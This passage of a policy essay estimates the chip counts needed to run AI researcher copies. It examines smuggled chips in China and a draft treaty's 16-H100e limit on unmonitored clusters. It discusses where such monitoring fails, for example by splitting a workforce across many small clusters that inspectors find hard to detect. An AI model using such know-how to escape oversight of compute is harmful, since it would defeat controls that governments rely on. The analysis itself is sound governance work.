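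Dean's researchers run on a hypothetical chip worth 100 H100e, and his forecast for that quarter is consistent with four of these chips sharing one loaded model. The smallest unit would then be 400 H100e, which would do the work of about 21,700 full-time people. His figure of 185 H100e for 10,000 researchers is less than half a unit. Two chips, each running the model separately at a slower speed, could together match about 12,500 people, so the actual minimum for 10,000 researchers would be 200 H100e.

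With real H100s the shortfall is much larger. Eight servers hold 64 H100s, which have just enough memory for the model and the caches of four copies. At Dean's figure for the H100's bandwidth, each copy writes about 45 tokens per second, and the four copies together do the work of 57 full-time people, compared with about 3,500 by his ratio.

At first, adding chips raises the number of researchers more than proportionally, because the model is already loaded and all the extra memory can go to copies that share it. About 300 H100s would have enough memory and bandwidth for 10,000 full-time researchers, but the chips would have to run at full arithmetic speed. At 30% utilisation, about 1,100 H100s would be needed, six times the table's figure.

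Counting chips in H100e hides differences in memory. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but, according to Epoch AI, 76% more memory. Thirty-six H200s can therefore hold the 10-trillion-parameter model that 36 H100s can't, although both count as 36 H100e.

An efficient open model needs far less. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. One server with eight H100s can hold the model with room for some caches, though that doesn't mean it can run the model well. At the AA-AgentPerf rates for another open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, 10,000 agents would need about 7,100 H200s, or 174 GB300s (about 435 H100e).

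The minimum for a given level of ability also falls quickly. Epoch AI found that the performance of the best models becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, open models in May 2026 were four months behind the best closed ones. If a very large model is the first to do a researcher's job, a much smaller one may be able to do it soon after.

### Chips for the experiments

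Researchers also need chips to test their ideas on. In Dean's split for late 2027, 35% for experiments and 6% for running AI researchers, each chip that runs researchers comes with almost six for their experiments. Applying that ratio to the table's figures for 10,000 researchers gives these totals:

- Dean, first quarter of 2027: 1,260 H100e instead of 185.
- Epoch AI: 3,300 instead of 490.
- Brain method: 67,000 instead of 9,900.

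Dean's own split for early 2027, 14% to 6%, would raise his 185 by less, to about 620. Either way, this multiplication is crude, because it implies that a researcher who runs on an inefficient model needs more experiments, and there is no obvious reason for that.

It makes more sense to ask how many chips each researcher needs, including those for experiments. Dean assumes that OpenAI had ten H100s per employee for experiments in 2024. At that rate, 10,000 AI researchers would need 100,000 H100e for experiments. Running the researchers themselves would take another 185 or 9,900 H100e, depending on the estimate, which adds less than 10% either way.

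Even ten chips per researcher may be too low, because Epoch AI later concluded that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, far more than Dean's 4%. Dean estimates that OpenAI rented 250,000 H100s on average, for 1,000 employees. If more than half of those chips ran experiments, each employee had over 125. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Epoch AI may count as experiments some work that Dean lists under training or synthetic data. Epoch AI also found that final training runs take a minority of research and development spending at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, based on documents the companies published when they went public.

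AI researchers could probably do research with fewer chips each than human researchers had in 2024, but how much this would slow their progress is disputed. The number of chips a research programme needs depends mostly on the size of that slowdown, which the table above doesn't include.

### The chips smuggled to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved many there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

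Isabel Juniewicz, who wrote the report, estimated the total in two ways. She first looked at exports, where indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100e were diverted or went missing. She lowered this figure to account for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to account for undetected cases, guessing that 10% to 80% of smuggling is detected, and got about 530,000. She then multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles and got about 700,000. The detection rate is the weakest part because it relies on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. An earlier estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000, well within her range.

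The table shows how many researchers these chips could run if they did nothing else.

| Smuggled chips (H100e) | Full-time researchers, Dean | Running copies, Dean | Full-time researchers, Epoch AI | Full-time researchers, brain method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 16 million | 220,000 | 5.9 million | 290,000 |
| 660,000 | 36 million | 500,000 | 13 million | 670,000 |
| 1.6 million | 87 million | 1.2 million | 33 million | 1.6 million |

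Every number in the table is more than 20 times the staff of the leading AI companies. Even at the upper end of Anthropic's cost per agent, the chips in the lowest smuggling estimate would run 33,000 agents. So China would have enough chips to run a large AI research workforce whichever smuggling estimate is right. It would also have enough if all smuggling stopped, because the 300,000 H100e allegedly smuggled equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal stock of about 1.2 million H100e.

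But no single buyer has all of these chips. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. When sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for complete servers and 400 for loose cards, though CNAS warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable.

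If the 1,200 chips in an average server listing were H100s, they would be more than twice as many as needed to run 10,000 full-time AI researchers at Epoch AI's ratio. At OpenAI's 2024 rate of ten chips per person, they would provide experiments for only 120 people. The whole smuggled stock would supply 66,000 people at that rate, or about 5,300 at 125 chips each. If smuggled chips matter to Chinese AI research, it is probably because they allow more experiments.

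### A treaty limit of 16 H100e

Some proposals to restrict AI development would limit how many chips anyone may own without supervision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out one of the most detailed, a draft treaty. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. To enforce this, countries would have to move every cluster with the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor.

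Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s mainly by estimating how long illegal training would take. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. The limit also leaves hobbyists unaffected, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They call their numbers best guesses and say the limit might have to fall to 8.

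None of that reasoning concerns how many AI researchers 16 H100e could run. The ratios give 870 full-time researchers on Dean's early-2027 figures, 330 on Epoch AI's and 16 by the brain method. Sixteen actual H100s could not run Dean's 870, because they hold only a quarter of his 10-trillion-parameter model. But he expects the leading model to shrink to 2 trillion parameters by the end of 2027, and 16 H100s could hold that with 280 gigabytes to spare, enough for 11 copies with his 25-gigabyte caches, or about 32 if the caches shrink with the model. At 45 tokens per second each, those copies would do the work of 150 to 450 full-time people by Dean's reckoning. He forecasts that this model will be superintelligent, and the treaty's limit would let its owner run it without telling anyone.

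The treaty Scher and colleagues propose is meant to stop development before anyone trains a model that can automate much of AI development. They acknowledge that if such a model already exists, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would take more invasive measures. That condition has become less hypothetical since they wrote, now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research work by the company's own count.

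A workforce is also easier to split up than a training run. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while AI researchers mostly exchange text and code. At Epoch AI's ratio, 10,000 researchers would fit on 31 separate clusters of 16 H100e, at a cost of about $15 million. The draft treats chips as one cluster if the links between servers exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if the chips are networked to work on the same job. The second rule would forbid this arrangement too, but inspectors would have to find the clusters to enforce it.

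Suppose a government wanted to keep any unmonitored cluster from running more than 100 full-time researchers. Davidson's ratio would put the limit below 1 H100e, Epoch AI's at about 5, and the brain method's at about 100. These estimates differ too much to be used to choose a limit, but any of the three limits would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and that clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

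A chip limit would restrict experiments much more than the number of AI researchers. At OpenAI's 2024 rate of ten H100e per person, sixteen H100e would supply experiments for fewer than two people. Someone running a few hundred AI researchers on an unmonitored cluster would have almost no computing power to test their ideas, especially since the researchers would already be using the chips. The limit could work fairly well even against a model that can do research if that research needs large experiments, but it would do little if AI researchers can find better algorithms through theory and very small tests.

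Better algorithms would weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year, and they note that the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink at the same rate. It would fall from 16 H100e to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. This is why their draft bans research on better training algorithms as well as large training runs.
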